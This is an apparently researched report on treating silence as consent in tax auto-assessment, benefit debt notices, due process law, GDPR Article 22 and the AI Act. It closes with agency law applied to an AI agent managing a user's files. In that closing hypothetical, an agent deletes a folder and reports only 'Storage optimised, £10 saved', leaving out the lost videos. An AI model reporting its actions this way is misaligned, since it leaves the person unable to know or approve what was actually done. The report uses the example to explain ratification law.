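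Taxpayers can now also open the notice of assessment and upload documents in a WhatsApp chat. SARS's *Monthly Tax Digest July 2026* (2026) recommends that people who have not received a text or email check online or through WhatsApp. More channels should mean fewer unread notices, but fraudsters imitate SARS, so a cautious person may delete a genuine message.

### A missing deduction of R24,000

Lerato Mokoena, a fictional office manager aged 40, earns R400,000 a year and pays R2,000 a month into a private retirement annuity. The fund leaves her out of its report to SARS. Her employer doesn't know about the payments and has withheld tax on her full salary. The table uses tax rates for the year ending February 2026 and excludes medical credits.

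| | Auto-assessment | Correct assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | R400,000 | R400,000 |
| Retirement deduction | R0 | R24,000 |
| Taxable income | R400,000 | R376,000 |
| Tax after the standard rebate | R69,272 | R61,832 |
| Tax already withheld | R69,272 | R69,272 |
| Refund | R0 | R7,440 |

SARS tells her the result is zero. The salary and the tax withheld are both correct, and the message gives her no reason to look further. If she does nothing, she loses R7,440, or about a week's pay.

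If a client had paid her R24,000 and nobody had reported it to SARS, she would save the same amount by staying silent. But she would be breaking the rule on filing, and SARS could bill her later.

In *Millions will get a tax SMS from SARS this July* (Dangazele, 2026), tax practitioner Rubene Ramdas says people may overlook retirement contributions, donations and medical costs they paid themselves. Ramdas works for an accounting firm and stands to gain when people seek advice, but SARS's *Filing Season 2026 Underway* (2026) also reminds taxpayers to check their retirement contributions and claim donations.

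### What 98 per cent acceptance proves

SARS's *Filing Season 2025 gets under way from 21 July to 20 October* (2025) reports that taxpayers had left 99.6 per cent of that year's auto-assessments unchanged. SARS published this on 18 July, when taxpayers still had three months to make corrections. Dangazele gives 98 per cent for last year. If both percentages apply to the 5.8 million assessments SARS had reported by July, the number of taxpayers who made changes grew from about 23,000 to about 116,000.

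Neither percentage measures accuracy, since Lerato would count as one of the people who accepted. The acceptance rate also depends on whom SARS chooses to auto-assess. *Why Was I Not Auto Assessed?* (2025) lists changes to the previous year's auto-assessment among the reasons for not getting one. This is sensible, because someone with extra deductions one year will often have them the next. But it also removes people who have shown that they check the figures, so the acceptance rate could rise even if the remaining assessments were no more accurate.

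### How much the authority can know

Random audits in Denmark provide better evidence on data reported by third parties. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 taxpayers. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties such as employers and banks had reported, and substantial for income that people reported themselves. This supports using employers' and banks' figures for income, but it is much weaker support for assuming that the same records contain every deduction.

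In *Automatic Tax Filing* (2022), Goodman, Lim and colleagues simulated completed US tax returns for a representative sample of people who had filed for 2019. They used only that year's third-party reports and each person's previous return, then compared the results with what people had actually filed. Between 41 and 48 per cent of returns, or 62 to 73 million, could have been completed accurately this way. The method worked best for people with lower incomes, unmarried people and those with fewer dependants.

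In the simulation, more than half of American filers would have had something to correct if the IRS had sent them all a completed return. South Africa's success rate could be much higher, because SARS can leave out complicated cases. American tax bills also depend on family circumstances that employers don't report, such as where a child lives. The simulation mainly shows how much the success rate depends on which people the tax authority chooses.

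### Which mistakes people correct

In the laboratory experiment in *Less Cheating?*, Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2021) knew each participant's income and could enter a wrong figure on the form. They found that correctly prefilled forms made participants more honest. When the figure was wrong, participants were much better at correcting errors that cost them money than errors that benefited them.

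This suggests that among people who stay silent, errors in their favour are more common than errors against them. But the participants knew their true income and had the form in front of them, whereas Lerato would have to open the assessment and notice that something is missing.

A Finnish study is closer to Lerato's case. In the 1990s, some Finns received completed returns while others still got blank ones. Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, found that people with completed returns tended to claim less in deductions they had to add themselves. Some may have stopped making doubtful claims, which would be an improvement. Others probably assumed the form was complete and gave up money they were entitled to.

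Critics of auto-assessment can therefore object that it causes losses nobody records. Robodebt's errors produced debt notices that could be counted and later cancelled, whereas an unclaimed deduction leads to no complaint or reversal, and SARS's statistics count the taxpayer as satisfied.

A Danish reform incidentally made a loss of this kind measurable. Danes used to enter their charitable donations themselves, but from 2008 charities reported them and the tax authority filled in the deduction. Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, found that the number of people claiming the deduction roughly doubled. If the number of donors stayed about the same, around half of those entitled to the deduction had not been claiming it. The total amount deducted rose by much less, so most of the missing claims were small.

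Those Danes had lost money under a system that required them to enter the deduction themselves, so auto-assessment did not create the problem, and it does not solve it unless someone reports the deduction. SARS could estimate how much people like Lerato are losing by auditing a random sample of unchanged assessments and counting the refunds it should have paid as well as the tax it missed.

### More time to claim in Denmark and France

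The Danish tax authority publishes a completed assessment each March for about five million people. They can correct it until 1 May, and it stands if they don't. The authority fills in many deductions from third-party reports, but commuters generally have to check or enter their own travel details.

France introduced automatic declarations in 2020 for households whose income the tax office already knew and that had not reported a change in their circumstances. About 12 million households qualified that year, nearly a third of the total. If such a household does nothing, the tax office treats its return as filed, so parents with a new baby, for example, have to add the child themselves.

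| | Ordinary deadline for 2025 income | Later claim for overpaid tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa (year to February 2026) | 23 October 2026 for most employees | Needs an extension, on reasonable grounds |
| Denmark | 1 May 2026 | Until 1 May 2029 |
| France | Late May or early June 2026 | Until 31 December 2028 |

If Lerato lived in Copenhagen and found her pension statement in 2027, she would need to prove the payments but not explain why she was late. In South Africa she would also need a good reason for the delay, and "I didn't notice" may not be one. The first deadline is earlier in both European countries, but silence is less risky there because taxpayers have years to undo its effect.

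### Refunds and neutral notices

SARS paid R33 billion in refunds to 3.1 million taxpayers between 1 July and 19 October 2026, according to ITWeb. The total includes refunds to people who filed ordinary returns. In allAfrica's *SARS Says R40 Billion Went Back to South Africans Last Year* (2026), Commissioner Johnstone Makhubu describes the filing season as a period when SARS pays out more than it collects.

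Requiring a reply before paying refunds would also hurt people who stay silent. Goodman and colleagues tentatively estimated that 12 million Americans who had not filed for 2019 were due a total of $9 billion in refunds. People who must file to get a refund lose all of it if they stay silent, but auto-assessment would pay them whatever refund the records support.

A refund can also make a mistake harder to notice. If SARS sent Lerato R2,000 when it owed her R9,440, she would probably be pleased with the R2,000. Some taxpayers who stay silent get a bill instead, and they owe interest if they pay it late.

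The neutral wording is harder to evaluate, because none of these studies compared it with accusatory wording. Easing stigma and fear made no difference in the IRS experiment on unclaimed tax credits, so a friendlier message may not make more people check their assessment. But the consequences of staying silent depend heavily on what the authority concludes from it. Lerato loses R7,440 she should have received, whereas Michigan penalised silent people for fraud.

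## What the law requires before silence can bind

South Africa's parliament has authorised SARS to treat Lerato Mokoena's silence as acceptance, and other legislatures have given their tax and benefit offices similar powers. Courts and data protection laws limit these powers. In the United States, the Constitution governs how hard an authority must try to reach people and what chance to object it must give them. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Under both, silence can still bind someone who never saw the letter, as long as the authority followed the required steps.

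### Letters that come back

The leading American case on notice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank that managed a pooled fund for many small trusts asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would settle the accounts for everyone with an interest in the fund, and beneficiaries who did not object would lose the right to sue the bank for mismanaging their money. State law let the bank notify them through a newspaper, even though it had many of their addresses.

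In Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an authority must give "notice reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" and give them an opportunity to object. The bank had to write to trust beneficiaries whose addresses it knew, but a newspaper notice was enough for those it could not reasonably trace. The Court accepted that some letters would not arrive. All the beneficiaries had the same interest in honest accounts, so an objection from anyone who received a letter would protect the rest. That reasoning does not apply to benefit debts, because one person's successful objection normally cancels only that person's debt.

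The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) deals with an authority that knew its letters had failed, whereas nobody had told the bank in *Mullane* that a particular letter had. Gary Jones bought a house in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1967 and moved out when he and his wife separated in 1993. His mortgage company paid the property tax until he paid off the mortgage in 1997, and after that nobody paid the tax. In 2000 the state sent a certified letter to the house warning him that it might sell the property. No one was home to sign, and the post office returned the letter marked "unclaimed". A second letter came back the same way, and the state sold the house, worth $80,000, for $21,042.15. Jones learned of the sale when his daughter received an eviction notice from the buyer.

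The Court held, by five votes to three, that the state should have taken further reasonable steps before selling. Chief Justice Roberts compared the state to an official who watches the postman drop a stack of letters down a storm drain and does nothing. The state could have sent the letter again by ordinary post, which needs no signature, put a notice on the door, or written to "occupant". It did not have to search the phone book or other government records. Arkansas argued that Jones had failed in his legal duty to keep his address up to date, but the Court held that this did not excuse the state from giving adequate notice.

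Australia has no equivalent constitutional rule. Centrelink did phone Deanna Amato after a registered letter came back, but it went ahead within an hour of its second message, so the calls gave her little chance to respond.

*Jones* gives authorities a reason to avoid learning that a letter has failed, because that knowledge triggers the duty to do more. Certified post provides this information and ordinary post often doesn't. The US government warned the Court that states would switch to methods that gave them less information. The majority rejected the argument, but the concern is more serious now that agencies post notices to online accounts. An agency can easily record whether anyone has opened a message. If its log shows that nobody has, it is in much the same position as Arkansas with the unclaimed letter. It is less certain that a court would require a follow-up when a debt of a few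 hundred dollars is at stake rather than a house.

Courts can also consider whether the sender knew that a method of notice sometimes fails. In *Greene v. Lindsey* (1982), process servers in Louisville had taped eviction papers to the doors of public housing tenants, knowing that children sometimes tore them down. Tenants said they learned of the case only after losing it by default. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this notice was inadequate.

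A person who already knows about proceedings may still be entitled to notice of the deadline for responding. The City of New York knew that a railway that owed it money was in bankruptcy, but it missed the deadline for claims, which the bankruptcy court had announced in newspapers. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had not received reasonable notice, and called publication "a poor, and sometimes a hopeless, substitute" for telling someone directly. By the same reasoning, Ruth Keller still needed notice that she had 28 days to dispute her son's address, even though she knew that she received a housing benefit.

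### Weighing a debt notice under Mathews

Even when notice is adequate, courts must decide how much of a hearing the person should get, and when. American courts usually do this with a test from the case of George Eldridge, who began receiving disability benefits in 1968. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health in March 1972, which he completed. The agency consulted his doctors, told him it thought his disability had ended, and invited him to respond. He responded, but the agency stopped his benefits. He argued that it should have given him a hearing first.

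The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets out what a court must weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on being poor, the decision rested largely on medical reports, and a person who won later would receive all the withheld payments. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on.

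If an American court applied the test to Ruth's notice, her interest would be closer to that of the welfare recipients, because the office takes the £780 out of money she needs for rent. The office's procedure would look more like the one in Eldridge's case if she could still produce the lease in June and recover the first instalment, but much worse if the debt were final by then.

To illustrate the risk of error, in the earlier example the office sent 10,000 letters, 1,000 of which contained wrong estimates, and 400 of those 1,000 recipients did not reply. If 6,000 people stayed silent in total, and phoning a landlord cost £10, checking every silent case would cost £60,000. If the calls exposed 300 of the 400 mistakes, the office would spend £200 to prevent each wrong debt of £780.

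A formal hearing would do less here, although it sounds like stronger protection. Preparing one for every silent tenant at £100 each would cost £600,000. Someone who missed the first letter will often miss the invitation too, so perhaps 20 of the 400 would attend, at a cost of £30,000 per mistake prevented. These costs are invented, but the hearing does less because it relies on the tenant to act, and the value of a safeguard for silent people depends on whether it works without their taking part.

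Judges do not usually do this calculation, and they often accept an agency's view of what it can afford. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test leaves out values such as dignity and equality. Even so, Michigan's unemployment agency would have had trouble passing the test, because its penalties were heavy and it is much harder to judge from a file whether someone has lied than whether a back injury has healed.

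### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

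If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office will normally rely on a statute instead. Article 22 requires that statute to include "suitable measures" to protect people, but lets the legislature choose them. The people in this report's cases therefore have a less definite right to contest a decision than a bank customer who is refused a loan.

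The Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

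The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA might have avoided answering for the result by saying that it didn't make the decision, and the lender by saying that it didn't know how the score worked.

The ruling concerned a private contract, but its reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys address checks from a data company and stops the benefit after nearly every match. It is harder to apply to the Dutch childcare scandal, which the campaign group Liberties cites in its warnings about automated welfare decisions. In that case, a high score led to a manual review, not directly to a refusal. If an office stopped a parent's money as soon as the score came in, that would be closer to what SCHUFA's customers did than if it only asked questions.

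### The official who signs an unanswered case

Suppose an official has to approve every debt before the office collects it, and she approves 300 files like Ruth's in one morning. Each file contains an address match, a copy of the letter and a note that no reply has come. An authority would want to argue that a human made these decisions, so Article 22 does not apply.

Guidance from European data protection authorities requires human involvement in a decision to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, holding that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers. The drivers had relied on their GDPR right to see their own data. Turki (2026) also highlights this use of the GDPR in *Workplace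 Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

When the affected person hasn't replied, even a competent official may have nothing to consider. If she can phone the landlord, or refuse a debt when the match looks weak, and sometimes does, her involvement is real. But if the rules require her to confirm every undisputed estimate, she adds only a signature, and the decision is solely automated in substance. An office could test this by counting how often its staff depart from the estimate when no reply has come. If they have never done so in 10,000 cases, and random checks show that hundreds of those estimates were wrong, it would be hard to call their review meaningful.

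The authority's best argument is that Parliament, not a computer, gave silence its effect. The official checked that the letter went out and that the deadline passed, which is all the statute required of her. But the £780 came from the address match, and neither check could show whether that figure was right. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by separating the calculation from the final step. The Court of Justice does not seem to have decided a case about silence, so applying the ruling to silence is an inference from the court's reasoning.

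The safeguard in Article 22 is human intervention by the organisation using the data, so an authority cannot satisfy it by arguing that Ruth was the human in the process because she could have objected.

She could win this argument and still owe the debt. If a statute authorises the automated decision, the dispute is then about whether its safeguards are suitable, and a 28-day right of reply is a weak safeguard for the people least able to use it.

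### What the authority has to explain

People can object more easily if they know how the authority reached its figure. The GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice clarified what this means. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit inadequate.

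The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used personal data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

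That kind of explanation would have helped the man in the Robodebt example whose debt came entirely from averaging. Centrelink could have written: "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight. If you earned nothing while you were on benefit, you owe nothing." He would have known at once what was wrong and which payslips to look for.

Article 86 of the AI Act, a 2024 EU law, goes further in one respect by giving people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a significant decision that they think has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when an official signs it. The right covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits and AI that assesses creditworthiness,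 but not AI used for ordinary tax assessments.

The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 and Michigan's logic trees would probably fall outside it, even though they did more damage than many systems that use machine learning. Article 22 does not exclude such software, because a decision can be automated however simple the program is.

Both rights to an explanation also depend on the person asking for one. The people who most need help have not replied to the first letter, and few of them will write to ask for the logic behind the estimate. An authority would reach more of them by including the explanation in the notice.

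### The position in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the right in Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It also proposed making clear that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi then welcomed an early compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the new structure.

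By May the member states had gone back to wording the rule as a right. The explanatory text of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from that month, still seems to accept that a company may automate a contract decision a human could have made. This matters to lenders and insurers but makes little difference to a benefits office, which acts under a statute.

EU governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament has not settled its own. A committee text from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Talks between the institutions had not begun by 23 November (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).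 The responsible commissioner hopes for Parliament's position in early 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expects it to take longer. Article 22 therefore applies unchanged.

The governments used silence for one step in this process. The Council of the EU told national delegations that its decision to consult an advisory committee would count as adopted unless someone emailed a comment by 16:00 on 3 February 2026. The delegations are professionals who expect such messages, and little depended on the answer.

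The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a deal in May on a new timetable, under which the rules for systems such as those used for benefits start on 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) reports that the deal also covers the duty to tell people that an organisation uses such a system to make decisions about them.

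Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept its original application date. But a claimant who relied on it now would probably face the objection that the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply yet.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. These rules took effect in February 2026, a month before HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks. HMRC says its staff make the decisions, so the new safeguards would apply to an unanswered case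 only if a court found that staff had no meaningful involvement in it.

In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language information for the public, and an independent body to monitor and audit the decisions. The government accepted this in principle and consulted on it from late 2024 to early 2025, but Parliament does not seem to have passed a general law since. A narrower privacy reform from 2024 will require government agencies and many companies, from 10 December 2026, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer or with substantial help from one, and what kinds of personal information the computers use.

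| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | In force, unchanged |
| EU proposal to amend Article 22 | Under negotiation |
| AI Act duty to tell people about high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Original start date of August 2026, but of doubtful use before December 2027 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
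| Australian privacy policy duty | Starts on 10 December 2026 |
| General Australian law on automated decisions | Not passed |

The Australian privacy reform would not have protected many people from Robodebt, because a former student who does not open letters from Centrelink is very unlikely to read its privacy policy.

### Who should have to find the mistake

Most of these laws rely on the affected person to challenge the decision. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend that approach in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue that audits and impact assessments examine whole systems and can miss a mistake in one person's case, which that person is often best placed to notice. Requiring the decision-maker to answer an individual also creates accountability and treats the person as someone whose account matters.

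Kaminski and Urban think that the details of the right are important and that a bare right to complain may achieve little. American credit card law, for example, requires more. A customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days of the bill can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised the main objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which is that individual rights rely on people who mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use them. The cases support this. Very few Robodebt recipients got a formal review, and in Michigan the right to appeal did not protect tens of thousands of people who had good grounds to use it. A better complaints procedure would have helped some of them, but not those who didn't know about the accusation.

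In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require an organisation to justify a high-risk inference about someone before acting on it. The organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. Spreading an annual salary over 26 fortnights would have failed the last requirement, whether or not anyone complained.

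The United States has had a version of this in law since 1988, when it passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. The Act applies when federal agencies compare their records with each other's, or with a state's, to check people's benefits. An agency generally may not cut a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. If the match concerns income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it, and the period in which they had it, which is the check Centrelink skipped.

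The Act has large gaps. It exempts matches for tax administration, so it does not restrain IRS notices about unreported income. It did not stop Michigan from comparing benefit claims with employers' wage reports, because those were the state's own records. An agency can also skip verification for some simple information about benefits if an internal board is highly confident that the data are accurate.

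Verification can harm the person as well as burden the authority. A call to a former employer can reveal that someone was on benefit, and a call to Ruth's landlord could cause trouble if her son had in fact moved in. If the authority writes to the person first, it can avoid the call whenever they reply with proof. It can then verify only the unanswered cases before it collects anything, which in the worked example means 6,000 calls instead of 10,000. This keeps the benefits that Kaminski and Urban see in contestation for people who can object, without collecting money from everyone else on an unchecked estimate.

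The law could also let one person's objection help others, as a beneficiary's would have in *Mullane*. The Australian tribunal's early decisions against income averaging helped only the people who brought those cases. If the law had required the department to recheck every debt based on the same assumption, those few people could have protected hundreds of thousands who had not objected.

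## How an agent can infer what an absent person wants

A benefits office may gain when a claimant stays silent about a wrong bill. An agent, by contrast, works for the person whose wishes it estimates, so its wrong guesses cost that person money. It still has to decide what to do when the person doesn't answer.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent manages files and subscriptions for Anna Reid, an architect. While she is travelling, it finds an old folder of site videos in paid storage. Deleting the folder before the plan renews would save her £10, but if she still needs the videos, replacing them would cost £200. The agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that she would want the folder deleted. It messages her and gets no reply.

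### When silence makes a contract

In 1862 an English court considered whether one person can treat another's silence as agreement. Paul Felthouse thought he had bought his nephew's horse for £30, while the nephew thought the price was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. Felthouse offered to split the difference and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine." According to Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley*, the nephew did not reply, but he told his auctioneer not to sell the horse. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and Felthouse sued him. The court held that Felthouse had never owned the horse, because he could not impose a sale on his nephew by making him write back to refuse it.

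Felthouse probably guessed his nephew's wishes correctly. The nephew wanted the horse kept out of the auction, presumably because he meant his uncle to have it. But guessing correctly did not give Felthouse the right to act on the guess.

American law starts from the same rule and allows some exceptions. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) explains the three in section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law:

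- The person accepts services that they could have refused, with reason to know that the other side expects payment.
- The offer allows acceptance by silence, and the person stays silent intending to accept.
- Because of earlier dealings, it is reasonable to expect the person to speak up if they don't want the offer.

The second exception might have covered the nephew, but it is hard to apply because it depends on an intention that only the silent person knows. Williston points out in *Sec 91a Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept* that silence can have many causes, and is ambiguous even when the person making the offer has said that no reply will mean yes.

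Anna's past responses are more useful to her agent. If she has always objected within a day to deletions she disliked and ignored the rest, a day of silence suggests that she doesn't mind a deletion. But she was at her desk then, and the pattern may not hold while she is abroad.

In Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, an American court held a seller to an order for meal that the seller had never answered. The seller's salesman had a weekly chance to reject the order, and the company could have written or telegraphed on any day. Meanwhile, the buyer believed he had a contract. Binding a company by its silence in these circumstances is fairer than binding a traveller who may not have seen the message.

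### Approving an act afterwards

Agency law fits Anna's case more closely, because she chose to have an agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to. That authority ends once the circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Human agents may therefore act on inferred wishes, as long as the inference starts from something the principal said or did. These rules were written for people and companies, so they apply to software only by analogy.

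A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, which binds her as if she had authorised it. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal who learns of the act does not consent merely by staying silent, even if she knows all the material facts. Her silence can count as consent if past dealings gave the other party reason to expect an objection, or if she knowingly keeps the benefit. In South Africa, it counts only if her conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

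California's standard jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, cites a case holding that a principal must know the facts to ratify an act, whether in words or by implication. Suppose Anna's agent deletes the folder and reports, "Storage optimised, £10 saved." If she reads this and doesn't object, she has approved saving £10 but not losing the videos, which the agent didn't mention.

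DeMott describes a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The opposing insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court refused to assume so without examining the facts further, because nothing he had signed indicated that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

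However, a principal cannot always protect herself by not looking. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (Justia, 2019), the owner of a borrower's student loans had hired a servicing company, which hired debt collectors who allegedly made unlawful calls. A federal appeals court held, with one judge dissenting, that a jury could find the owner had ratified the calls. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2019), the court thought the owner might have done so through "willful ignorance". If Anna muted her agent's reports knowing that it was deleting other people's files, she would have a weaker excuse than if the reports had never reached her.

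Lawyers have disagreed about how to treat a principal's silence after a direct question. In Germany, the other party to an unauthorised contract can demand a decision from the principal, and two weeks of silence counts as refusal. DeMott notes that an early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated silence as approval, and that a later version went back to treating it as refusal. Either rule ends the uncertainty, but only the refusal rule protects a principal who never received the question.

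### Looking after someone's affairs without being asked

German law also covers a person who steps in without instructions, such as a neighbour who finds water running out of an empty flat. The German Civil Code requires the neighbour to serve the owner's interests, taking account of the owner's "real or putative intent" (official translation, Federal Ministry of Justice). Putative intent, often called presumed will, is what the owner would probably want. The neighbour must tell the owner as soon as appropriate and wait for a decision, unless waiting is dangerous.

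The neighbour can therefore call a plumber at once and normally recover the cost. If the danger was imminent, he is liable for damage only if he caused it deliberately or through gross negligence. But he might also replace the bathroom tiles because he thinks the owner would like new ones, even though no danger prevents him from asking first. If he should have realised that the owner would object, he must pay for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully.

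The owner's presumed will therefore applies mainly until the owner can answer. Anna's agent can wait for her answer, since keeping the folder would lose her £10 at most.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

The best measurements of how accurately people infer each other's wishes come from medicine. When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. An unconscious patient cannot say whether the surrogate was right, so researchers give hypothetical scenarios to patients who can still answer and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers.

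Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Most scenarios concerned treatment that would save or prolong the patient's life. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

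*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71 per cent, but the results it covers range from 33 to 100 per cent. In two of the older studies it reviews, surrogates predicted better after discussions of the patient's preferences or values, so such discussions may still help.

Surrogates can predict choices accurately overall and still understand the individual poorly. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, 195 of the patients would have accepted a clot-dissolving drug, and the surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the choices correctly. Someone who answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

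An agent could have the same weakness. It might correctly predict that the person wants to delete all the duplicate downloads and old installers, as nearly everyone does, but misjudge the one folder that would cost £200 to replace.

Some of the surrogates' mistakes may have causes other than poor prediction. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than the patient's preferences. Patients also change their minds, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent did so unpredictably. The article also states that surrogates do no better than chance. That is too pessimistic as a general claim, because surrogates are generally right more often than the roughly half expected from guessing between two options.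 In the hardest of the stroke scenarios, though, they agreed with patients no more often than chance.

### Replacing the relative with a model

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, this rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Surrogates are usually right 68 per cent of the time, and probably did better here because these scenarios were easier.

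In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences and use characteristics such as age, education and religion to predict what a similar patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the first test of this idea with machine learning. It used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and even a version that used only demographic data did better than the participants' partners. As the stroke study shows, how much such a model's accuracy reflects information about the individual depends on how many people gave the more common answer.

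Critics object that a prediction from age and religion does not respect a patient as an individual, even if it is accurate. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend an alternative, a language model further trained on text by or about the patient. They cite a study in which a model given interviews with people predicted their preferences, attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy. That is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. But the study was not about medical choices, and the group has not yet completed and formally tested its own predictor.

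*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that a few examples of a person's decisions may not be enough for a language model to predict that person's other decisions. Showing models 20 of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys brought little or no systematic improvement in their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when indecision was also an option, so the examples did contain useful information. Newer language models may make better use of such examples.

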